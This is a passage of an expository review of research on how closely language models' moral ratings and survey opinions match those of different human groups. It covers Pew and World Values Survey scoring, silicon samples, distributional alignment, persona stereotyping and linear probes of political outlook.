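Wu and Dreher studied a case where models rate people's characters much as humans do but rate their motives differently. A doctor learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. In the four versions of the scenario, she says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people, 125 and 742 in all, and five models rated her moral character and motives on six-point scales. In the comparison with the smaller group, the models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, though a correlation over four points is weak evidence. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01), but somewhat more eager to harm her colleague (+0.66). All five models rated her as more eager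 to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and little or no more eager to harm. Similar character ratings can therefore accompany different ratings of motive, but this doesn't show that the models have a different concept of good character, since they may apply the same standard as people and rate whistleblowers more favorably. In four of the five models, a wish to do harm also counted less against the doctor's character than it did for people, which comes closer to a difference in concept. But many of the models' ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, which can weaken such a relationship, and the study covers only one scenario.

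Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared grounds more directly, using 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the same verdict as most of the human annotators on 88% to 89% of the items. In one item, a driver says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it "irrelevant", while every model called it "morally wrong". Across the items about duties and excuses, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" and the models most often chose "morally wrong". This suggests that the models respond to the worst thing in the story, while people ask whether the excuse bears on the duty. But stealing the car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll,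 and the form allowed only one answer. The annotators also often disagreed with each other about grounds. When choosing from a list of moral principles for these items, the models differed from the annotators only slightly more than the annotators differed from one another. The average overlap (the principles both chose, as a share of those either chose) was 0.265 between two annotators and 0.235 between an annotator and a model. With only five annotators, all from a similar Central European background, the study can't establish how people in general would explain their verdicts.

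## Whose judgments do models match best?

The five annotators whom Machidon and colleagues compared with models had similar Central European backgrounds, and the raters in many other studies were Americans. A model that matches them may match other people much less well. Even a model that matches the average of a more mixed population may match some of its members much less well than others, since a model that always matches one half of a population can still correlate at 0.95 with the overall average. To find out whom a model resembles, researchers have given models questions from opinion surveys that record people's country, party, religion, age and education, and compared the models' answers with those of each group.

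### Scoring a match with a group

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to automation. For each question, they calculated the share of people choosing each answer in each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. To get comparable figures from a language model, they showed it the question with the answers labelled A, B, C and so on, noted the probability it gave each letter as the next word, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. They compared refusals to answer separately.

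They then measured the distance between the model's percentages and the group's. Many survey answers have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", and a model that is one step off should lose less than a model that is three steps off. The 1-Wasserstein distance allows for this. It is the least movement that would turn one set of percentages into the other, where moving a share costs its size times the number of steps. With N answers, the greatest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is

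score = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

and a model's match with a group is its average score over all the questions. A score of 1 means identical percentages.

Suppose that 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all". If a model gives each answer 25%, then 5% has to move one step and 15% has to move three, so the distance is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. The table compares this model with three that always give the same answer:

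| Model's answers | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "a great deal" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |

As with the Reddit dilemmas, a model can score well by ignoring the question and spreading its answers evenly. Real members of the group, each with one firm opinion, would average only 0.64. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean less than it seems to, and 0.65 isn't necessarily bad.

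### American groups

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all of them now obsolete. Four were base models, which had only learned to predict internet text. The developers had tuned the other five with human feedback. Roughly, people wrote or rated sample answers, and the developers trained the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. These are some of the scores for three OpenAI models:

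| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models were closest to moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to people who were liberal, well-off, well-educated, and either not religious or of a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models. All nine models matched people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers poorly.

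The tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched every group in the table less well than davinci did. The drop was smallest for liberals, from 0.774 to 0.721. The main reason for the poorer match is that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions. It also gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, while liberals are more divided. When Santurkar's team adjusted each political group's percentages so that the most common answer dominated, text-davinci-003 came close to the adjusted views of liberals and moderates.

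The high scores for ada probably have the opposite cause, which is that it spreads its probability fairly evenly whatever the question. It was the smallest model in OpenAI's range, yet it matched every group in the table better than the other eight models did, which would be odd if the scores measured understanding. It alone came no closer to a group when told to answer as a member. An even spread would explain both results. It would also make a model match moderates best without knowing anything about them, if moderates give more mixed answers than people at either end of politics.

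The group a model matched best also changed with the topic. Even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion. On average across traits such as party, income and education, the group it matched best overall was its best match on only 58% of topics.

### Countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made the same kind of comparison between countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They put 2,556 questions to one Anthropic model, most from Pew's international polls and the rest from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and morality. Their score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also compares two sets of percentages but ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would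 get the same score as one that always answered "not at all".

The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers more like those of people who speak these languages. Even in the countries the model matches best, people's answers can differ widely from its own. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model assigned a probability of about 1% to the economy, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

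Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked an OpenAI GPT model each World Values Survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. For each country, they correlated the model's answers with people's average answers across all the questions. Among the 49 countries with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation tended to be weaker in more distant countries (r = −0.70). They describe the model's psychology as WEIRD, psychologists' term for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

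Of the traits in that list, being rich may matter most. How closely a country's answers matched the model's correlated at 0.85 with both its income per head (on a logarithmic scale) and its score on the UN's Human Development Index. Both correlations were stronger than the one with cultural distance. Uruguay was one of the two countries closest to GPT, and GPT was an outlier on two of the main dimensions along which countries' answers vary, so its answers were not simply those of a typical Westerner.

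Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces ten survey questions to two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The version published in 2024 covers five OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories.

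GPT-4o's position was 0.20 units from Finland's, 4.10 from Jordan's and 3.95 from Ghana's. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the traditional-secular dimension, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional. The researchers had told the models to answer as "an average human being" or similar. If GPT-4o's answers were predictions of the average person's, they were poor ones, because most people aren't much like Finns.

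### What newer models add

These early results concern models that few people now use, but the lean towards self-expression seems to have lasted. According to a summary by the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models, and most landed in the self-expression half of the map. The models were also far apart from each other. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shared the most extreme position.

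Earlier work had suggested that a developer's country mattered more than this. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones. Its own conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that US values persist in Chinese models. Powdthavee's *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) cites a finding by Haslett and colleagues that all frontier models, including Chinese ones, are closer to Western populations than to the Chinese population, even when questioned in Mandarin. But in *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) found differences in cultural outlook between ChatGPT and China's ErnieBot. These results can all be true, since a Chinese model may be more collectivist than ChatGPT and still closer to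 Americans than to people in China.

The language of the question seems to matter less than one might expect. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (*Multilingual != Multicultural*, 2025) compared models with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and warn that a model can be skilled in a language without matching its speakers' values. Aksoy (*Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, 2024) gave a moral questionnaire to four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, in eight languages. Answers varied with the language, but only some models adapted to different cultures. Powdthavee had six frontier models rate moral scenarios from 1 to 5 in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. In 15 scenarios that hinted at problems such as corruption, the standard deviation of the average ratings across languages was at most about a third of a point.

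*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts World Values Survey respondents into five types by their values instead of their country. Current models come closest to the rarest type, the 10.5% of respondents who combine independence with an extreme interest in power. Models that simply answered like Americans would be expected to come closest to the most common type, the 37.1% who value independence and new experiences and are concentrated in English-speaking countries and East Asia. Even the closest type may be far from the models' answers, so this may be another sign that models have a pattern of answers that no human group shares.

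Studies of newer models have focused on countries and languages. At least one study, a 2025 comparison by Münker, relates to political party. It examined how far models from the United States, France and China lean towards liberal values. For religion, age and education, the figures from Santurkar's team come from models several generations old. Tuning methods have changed so much since then that models may no longer match the same groups best.

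### Do models know how much cultures disagree?

A model can also estimate how other people's answers differ. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, using 19 moral topics from the World Values Survey in 55 countries and eight from a 2013 Pew survey in 39 countries. They compared the probabilities a model gave to "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and to the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". They repeated this with other pairs of phrases and combined the differences into a score for each country and topic.

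In the World Values Survey data, the variance between countries averaged 0.075 per topic for people's scores, but only 0.004 to 0.021 for the models' scores. For the Pew topics, the figures were 0.138 for people and 0.006 to 0.032 for models. The models' scores also didn't reliably vary more on the topics that divide countries most, since none of the correlations between the human and model variances was statistically significant. Mohammadi's team conclude that models compress the differences between cultures.

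The five models in this comparison were versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the chatbots people use. The variances are also hard to compare, because a difference between log-probabilities has no natural equivalent on a survey scale. The team also made an avoidable error in the human figures by counting people who didn't answer as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If those who answered in some country averaged 4 and a tenth of respondents skipped the question, the country's score would drop to 3.6. Countries where people avoid a sensitive question would therefore look stricter than they are, which could exaggerate the differences between countries.

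In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a wider range of models. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with the Pew data, and GPT-3.5's at 0.54 and 0.57. Llama 3.3 70B's correlations were about 0 on both, and Llama 2 70B's were −0.33 and −0.60.

Llama 2's results probably reflect how it was scored rather than a reversed view of human morality. The OpenAI models had to state a number, while the team scored the other models by the probabilities of sentences, which can depend on much besides moral views, such as how often people write "never justifiable". The topics with the largest errors support this explanation, since they included stealing, taking bribes and a man beating his wife, all of which most people condemn. The correlations also mix two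 abilities, ranking topics by how much people generally object to them and predicting how views differ between countries. A model that rated theft as less acceptable than divorce would get a positive correlation even if it gave every country the same ratings.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. The study asked the models what percentage of people in each of 40 countries would choose each answer to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, though the placements were several years out of date. When the prompt named earlier years, the models understated real changes, reported changes in countries that had barely moved, and rarely reproduced a reversal.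 The study therefore also found flattening, but of change over time, and it gives little support to the idea that frontier models, like the small ones, show almost no difference between countries.

### Wording, format and training policy

Critics doubt that these scores measure anything stable. Röttger and colleagues (2024) argued that a model's answers to forced-choice questions change with the wording, and Khan and colleagues (2025) argued that measures of cultural alignment can be unreliable. Instability would matter because differences between groups are often tiny. For text-davinci-002, the scores for five income groups ranged from 0.758 for the poorest to 0.764 for the richest, so a slight change in the model's answers could reverse the order of the groups.

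Researchers have responded by varying their prompts. Santurkar's team changed the prompt layout and shuffled the answer order, and report that their results held. Tao's team described the respondent in ten different ways and saw no systematic effect. Daryani and colleagues asked models to state percentages, citing a finding by Liu and colleagues (2026) that such percentages correlated at more than 0.96 between original and altered prompts.

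These checks make the large differences more credible. GPT-4o was about twenty times as far from Jordan as from Finland, and three teams using different methods found the same lean towards rich Western countries. The checks give less support to fine-grained rankings, since a correlation of 0.96 allows many small shifts. They also don't show that a model would express the same views in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues call this an open question, and Tao and colleagues add that people's survey answers are known to correlate with their behaviour, but a model's may not.

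Even a stable answer may reflect a developer's policy more than what the model has learned about morality. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It assigned a probability of 67% to "depends on the situation" and less than 1% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose. When it could write freely, the model added that it had no personal beliefs on the matter because it was an AI system. This looks like the result of training to avoid taking sides, although a scoring formula treats it as an unusual opinion about sex.

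Such training might also hide differences that a model has learned. Powdthavee reasoned that people who live with corrupt institutions may talk about bribery more leniently, and that a model might pick this up from their language. In a first study, which named corruption openly, Powdthavee found no sign of this in 48,128 ratings. In the second, models' ratings differed more between languages when a scenario only hinted at corruption than when it was about a private matter such as deceiving a friend. Powdthavee suggests that explicit words trigger a uniform, trained response. This is still a conjecture, because the main planned comparison, between hinting at corruption and naming it, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

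### Who writes the text, who rates the answers and who sets the rules

The usual explanation for the Western lean is the training text. Durmus's model learned mostly from English text, and Atari and colleagues point out that people outside rich Western countries are less likely to be online or to write things that AI companies can easily collect. That fits the strong correlation between national wealth and the match. Internet access correlated with the match somewhat less, at 0.69, but wealth and internet access are too closely related to tell which matters more.

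Training text alone can't easily explain why OpenAI's base models and tuned models resembled different Americans. The people who gave feedback on the tuned models are an obvious possible cause. In a paper on an earlier tuned model, OpenAI reported that its raters were mostly young, many had college degrees, and almost none were 65 or over. Santurkar's team noticed that the groups the tuned models matched best resembled these raters, but cautioned that OpenAI may have used other raters for its commercial models. Raters also can't fully explain why the tuned models matched older people poorly, because the base models did too, and they were trained without rater feedback.

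Durmus's team found no strong link between how much feedback training their model received and which countries it resembled. Their raters were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Perhaps the training text largely determines which countries a model resembles, and feedback then changes which groups within those countries it resembles. To test this, researchers would have to score one model at each stage of its training against both countries and groups within them.

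Developers also write rules for their models. Anthropic trained the model that Durmus's team studied on principles that included considering perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers still resembled those of Americans more than those of most other people. Because OpenAI has published little about its training, Tao's team can only speculate that feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular and that an extra set of automatic rules partly reversed this in GPT-4. According to research by Pan and Xu, cited by Powdthavee, political content moderation in China affects how models answer questions about corruption and civil disobedience. Developers can also have good reasons not to seek a closer match, and Santurkar's team give racist views as an example. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, checks models' answers against human rights principles as well as the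 values of WEIRD countries.

### Siding with a group and understanding it

A model can predict an opinion without sharing it. Similarly, a model that rates the flood-wall charge unfair, as Ruth does, may still be able to explain exactly why Colin thinks it is fair. A low match with Colin's group would then show that the model favors Ruth's judgment, or that its developers trained it to, but not that it lacks Colin's concept of fairness.

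A model can misjudge even the groups it is supposed to resemble. When Tao's team told GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in Jordan, the distance between its answers and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. When they told it to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers were much closer to Finns' answers than to Jordanians', yet it predicted Jordanians' answers much better. PsyPost reports that in a study of 103,680 model responses, models consistently overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Canada.

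A model that predicts a group's survey answers matches only the group's verdicts. It could learn from news reports that most Jordanians consider religion very important without learning how that affects their judgment of a broken promise or an unequal inheritance. A better test would be to ask the model how Jordanians would judge new cases of this kind and why, then ask Jordanians whether they recognise their own reasoning in its answers.

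## Can a model represent the disagreement instead of the average?

Most groups agree about most things, so a model can match the ratings of several groups without representing how they differ. If the ratings of two equally large groups correlate at 0.80, a model that gives the overall average for both will correlate at 0.95 with each. We can conclude that a model represents the disagreement only if it predicts how the groups' ratings differ.

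Ruth and Colin's dispute shows why a model needs to learn how each person weighs the considerations. In the version where they share a concept of fairness, Ruth gives ability to pay a weight of 0.75 and Colin gives it 0.25, with the rest going to equal treatment, so they rate the flood-wall charge −2 and +2. Suppose the council then proposes an income tax with steeply rising rates, which scores −2 for equal treatment and +4 for ability to pay. With those weights, Ruth rates it 2.5 and Colin −0.5. A model that has learned only that Ruth objects to council taxes and Colin accepts them will wrongly predict that Ruth objects to this one and Colin accepts it.

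To get it right, a model must infer which features of a tax matter to Ruth and Colin and how each of them weighs those features. That is most of what sharing a concept means here. A model could produce the average ratings of the two taxes, 0 and 1, by any of many rules that neither Ruth nor Colin follows.

### How to test for it

A researcher could test whether a model understands a moral disagreement in seven steps:

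1. Write new cases after the model's training has ended, state all the relevant facts, and vary one consideration at a time. If the model gets example answers, keep some whole topics out of them, because a group's view of one gun law gives away its view of the next.
2. Collect ratings of every case from people in each group.
3. Estimate a noise ceiling for each group separately. The average of 60 raters is less stable than the average of 600, so the same error can be as good as possible for one group and poor for another.
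4. Find the disputed cases and score only those. Use a random half of the raters to pick the cases where the groups differ most, and the other half to score the model. With the same raters for both, some of the chosen gaps would be accidents, and a model that rightly predicted no gap would lose marks.
5. Compare the predicted gaps between groups with the real ones, in direction as well as size. A model that gives every group the same answer predicts no gaps and gets no credit. Compare the spread within each group too, since liberals also disagree with each other.
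6. Swap the labels. If the model's predictions for Republicans fit Democrats just as well, it isn't using the label.
7. Give the same task to people from outside each group, and to a simple rule such as "conservatives always rate it lower".

Several teams have carried out parts of this, mostly with opinion polls instead of moral cases.

### Silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to have a model answer as particular people would. For each respondent in a large American election survey, they gave GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) a short first-person backstory that included the person's race, gender, age, party, ideology and churchgoing. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called these simulated respondents a silicon sample.

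The vote GPT-3 produced matched the real person's in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. A correlation measure designed for two-way choices gave 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have included news reports of the 2020 votes.

However, the backstories included the person's party, and anyone who knows that can guess most votes. Among strong partisans, GPT-3 was right 97% of the time. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it was right only 53% to 62% of the time, not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that these people are the least interested in politics and the hardest for anyone to predict. To predict their votes, a model needs to know more than how Democrats and Republicans vote.

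In a harder task, the team gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and asked it for the twelfth. They then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly each pair of answers was associated. The associations in the silicon sample were on average only 0.026 weaker than among people. This comes closer to testing how attitudes are related. But Cramér's V doesn't show the direction of an association, so it could have been the same if churchgoers in the silicon sample had voted the opposite way from real churchgoers. Averaging also lets associations that are too strong cancel out others that are too weak.

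### Describing a group and answering for it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, separated what a model knows about a group's answers from how well it can produce them. They used political questions from Pew polls, questions from international surveys, and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. For a group such as Democrats or women, each model either stated what percentage would choose each answer or wrote out 30 answers in a row, as if polling 30 members. The table gives the average error as total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match:

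| Model | States the percentages | Writes 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 |

An even spread over all the answers would score 0.363. Every model did better when it stated the percentages than when it gave 30 answers. This is partly because 30 answers can't reproduce most percentages exactly, and even 30 random draws from the real answers would have an error of 0.115. But the models also did poorly on a task that required no knowledge of people. The team told them how often a biased coin came up heads and asked them to simulate a flip, and the probabilities they gave to "H" and "T" were far from the coin's actual odds.

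When the team used GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters, its error on the survey questions was 0.550, much worse than that of an even spread across the answers. Santurkar's and Durmus's teams used such probabilities to measure which people models resemble, so the low scores for some groups may be weak evidence of how well the models knew those groups.

Crowd workers who tried the same task on the political and book questions had an error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 when it stated percentages. Meister and colleagues give this result little weight, because people are known to be bad at guessing what the other party thinks, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. The result matters more for value concepts, because the crowd workers were competent speakers with ordinary ideas of what is fair or decent. An error of this size therefore can't show that a model lacks those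 ideas.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found an even wider gap in GPT-4o. On 100 Pew questions, its error was 0.22 when it stated the percentages and 0.46 when they pooled its answers as 100 personas, or imagined respondents. They also asked personas some of the questions 50 times each, and for 57% of these persona-question pairs the answer never changed. This isn't a fault in itself, since a real person would mostly repeat herself too, but each persona consisted of only six facts, such as race, age and party, which fit many people who disagree with one another.

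In the same experiments, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its attempts to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100. This kind of failure seems to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues also tested OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage of its training, on simple tasks such as giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. Its average error was 0.236 before instruction training and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after the successive stages that followed. A model can therefore get worse at reproducing a disagreement across its answers while still being able to describe it.

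The gap has persisted in newer work. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models that stated percentages for World Values Survey questions came within about 0.04 of the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match, while those that gave single answers were off by 0.23 to 0.38. The models were much worse at predicting individuals than groups. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether models could identify the direction of social effects and whether they reproduced those effects when simulating the people involved. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 on the first test and 0.453 on the second. The second score is the share of simulated effects that went the right way (66%) minus the share that went the wrong way (21%). *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two methods of building silicon samples with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and both produced samples that still differed meaningfully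 from real ones.

### Training on survey results

Researchers can also train a model on how groups have answered before. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 American groups. They adjusted each model so that the probability it gave each answer came closer to the percentage of the group that chose it. They then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew polls, most of them on contentious topics, and on 133 questions from a different organisation's survey.

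Like Santurkar's team, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of percentages. For Llama 3 70B on the Pew questions, the results were:

| Prediction | Distance from the group's answers |
|---|---|
| Even spread over all answers | 0.178 |
| Llama with the best prompt | 0.138 |
| Llama after training | 0.094 |
| A fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 |

The last row is another form of the noise ceiling. Prompting covered 27% of the distance from an even spread to that limit, and training covered 57%. Across all four models, training reduced the distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative, and it did about as well on the other organisation's survey.

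Suh and colleagues worked out the limit separately for each group. It was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over and 0.043 for people who hadn't finished high school, so an error of 0.04 would be as good as possible for the second group but three times the limit for the first. They also compared the predictions for one group with the answers of other groups. Real respondents with similar levels of education gave similar answers. A trained Llama 2 model's predictions followed this pattern, fitting a neighbouring group better than a distant one, but the untrained model's predictions didn't.

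The training data contained only two of the six education groups in this check, people without a high-school diploma and college graduates. Three of the other four have education levels between those two. A model could do well on those three by predicting answers between those of the two training groups, without having learned anything specific about, say, people who left college early. A quarter of the training data also produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. Perhaps much of that early gain came from learning how widely answers usually spread within any group, which would reduce the error without improving predictions of which groups disagree. Comparing the predicted and actual gaps between groups on each question would show whether the model had learned how the groups differ.

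*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that trained models do well on new questions in the same field, but that their success on another topic depends on how the two topics are related. For example, training on answers about politics helps with questions about trust in institutions. Someone who understood what a group means by "fair" in taxation should be able to apply the same idea to dividing an inheritance or ordering a waiting list for kidneys. If a model couldn't do this, that would suggest it had learned the group's views topic by topic.

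### When outsiders write the part

Naming a group in the prompt gives a model useful information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites C. Wang's analysis of the European Social Survey, in which adding a country's name raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though the improvement varied a lot from question to question. *SimBench* (2025), which compared 45 models on 20 datasets, found that even the best had limited ability to simulate people and that models did worse when simulating specific demographic groups.

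One reason may be that text naming a group often comes from people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, reasoned that people seldom mention their own identity when they write online. A phrase like "a blind person" may be at least as likely to come from a sighted writer as from a blind one. A model told to speak as a blind person might then produce a sighted person's idea of one.

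To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 Americans and asked them open-ended questions on topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in American society. For each of 16 identities, some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers checked which set of answers the models' personas resembled more. They used four models from 2023 and six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for a single question.

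On the question about life in America, the persona of a White person was significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political questions, the count was 27 of the 48 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 15 for a White person, so the problem depended on the subject as well as the group. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, described its views as "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

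The personas were also too alike. The researchers sorted each answer into one of five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the randomness setting didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Giving a persona a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of calling him a Black man, often brought the answers closer to those of real group members. This supports the explanation about training text, because writers' names appear beside their work far more often than their race does.

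Meister and colleagues also found that models caricatured Democrats. When models answered as Democrats about whether they would read a given book, they chose "very likely" 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time. Real Democrats chose those answers 12% and 33% of the time. Showing the models how Democrats had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the error, so the examples corrected at least part of the stereotype.

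In another of Argyle and colleagues' studies, people read lists of four words describing a political party and judged 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human-written ones to be human work. But a caricature can convince readers who share the model's stereotype, so this kind of check won't reveal a shared stereotype.

Wang and colleagues asked models to speak as a member of a group. They didn't test whether models could predict how a group's members would divide, a task models tend to do better. Their results also don't show how newer models would perform. But the argument about training text applies to prediction too, since a model could learn the percentages from polls and still learn the reasons behind them from the group's opponents.

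### Political outlook as a direction

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. One can treat each list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. A linear direction is a straight line through that space along which some quantity steadily increases, like the moral direction that Schramowski's team found in BERT. A point's position along the line is just a weighted sum,

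predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + …,

where the x's are the activations and the θ's are fixed weights. Researchers find the weights by fitting them to examples whose scores they already know, a method called linear probing.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in the models' activations that runs from liberal to conservative. They asked three open models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress, and recorded the activations just before the statement began. Political scientists have scored each politician from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), based on voting records. The models contain many attention heads, small components that draw information from other words in the text; Llama 2 has 1,024. For each head separately,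 the team fitted weights to half the politicians and used them to predict the other half's scores.

For the best head in each model, the predicted and real rankings correlated at about 0.85. The team had fitted the weights only to politicians, but they also predicted the slant of news outlets. Combining the 32 best heads in Llama 2 gave a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets. Formulas that allowed for curves hardly helped, raising Llama 2's best result from 0.854 to 0.855. When Kim and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction as a model was writing, its text became more liberal or more conservative.

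Party alone could account for most of the 0.85 correlation. Suppose the parties are equally large and every Republican's record is more conservative than every Democrat's, which is close to the truth for that Congress. A direction that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would give a rank correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would also require a correlation of about 0.4 within each party, so the models probably encode some information about who is a moderate.

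If disagreement about values lay along a few such directions, a model could store it very compactly. Ruth and Colin's formula already has this form, because w·a + (1 − w)·e is the same as

e + w(a − e).

Here w is a person's position on a line, and a − e is how strongly the case divides people at different positions. A model that had the values of a and e for any tax could work out w from a few of a new person's ratings and predict the rest. This would fit the idea that people share the same considerations but weigh them differently.

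A line between two groups' ratings doesn't prove that they disagree because they weight values differently. A straight line can join any two points, whatever the groups' reasons. Moderates' ratings provide better evidence. If they fall on the line between the two camps in case after case, differences in weight are a good explanation. If they are scattered elsewhere, the line only summarizes the two camps. A single political axis can also mix separate disputes. A voter may want both higher taxes and stricter abortion laws, for instance. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues) addresses this problem by using several dimensions.

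Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that adopting a political persona also changes how a model relates ideas to one another. They built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, from pairs of opposite words, and measured how closely the axes lined up. A value of 1 means that two axes point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they point in opposite ways. These are some results for Llama 3.1 8B:

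| Pair of ideas | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "Liberal" and "good" | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| "Collective" and "good" | 0.29 | close to 0 |
| "Hard" and "good" | close to 0 | 0.29 |

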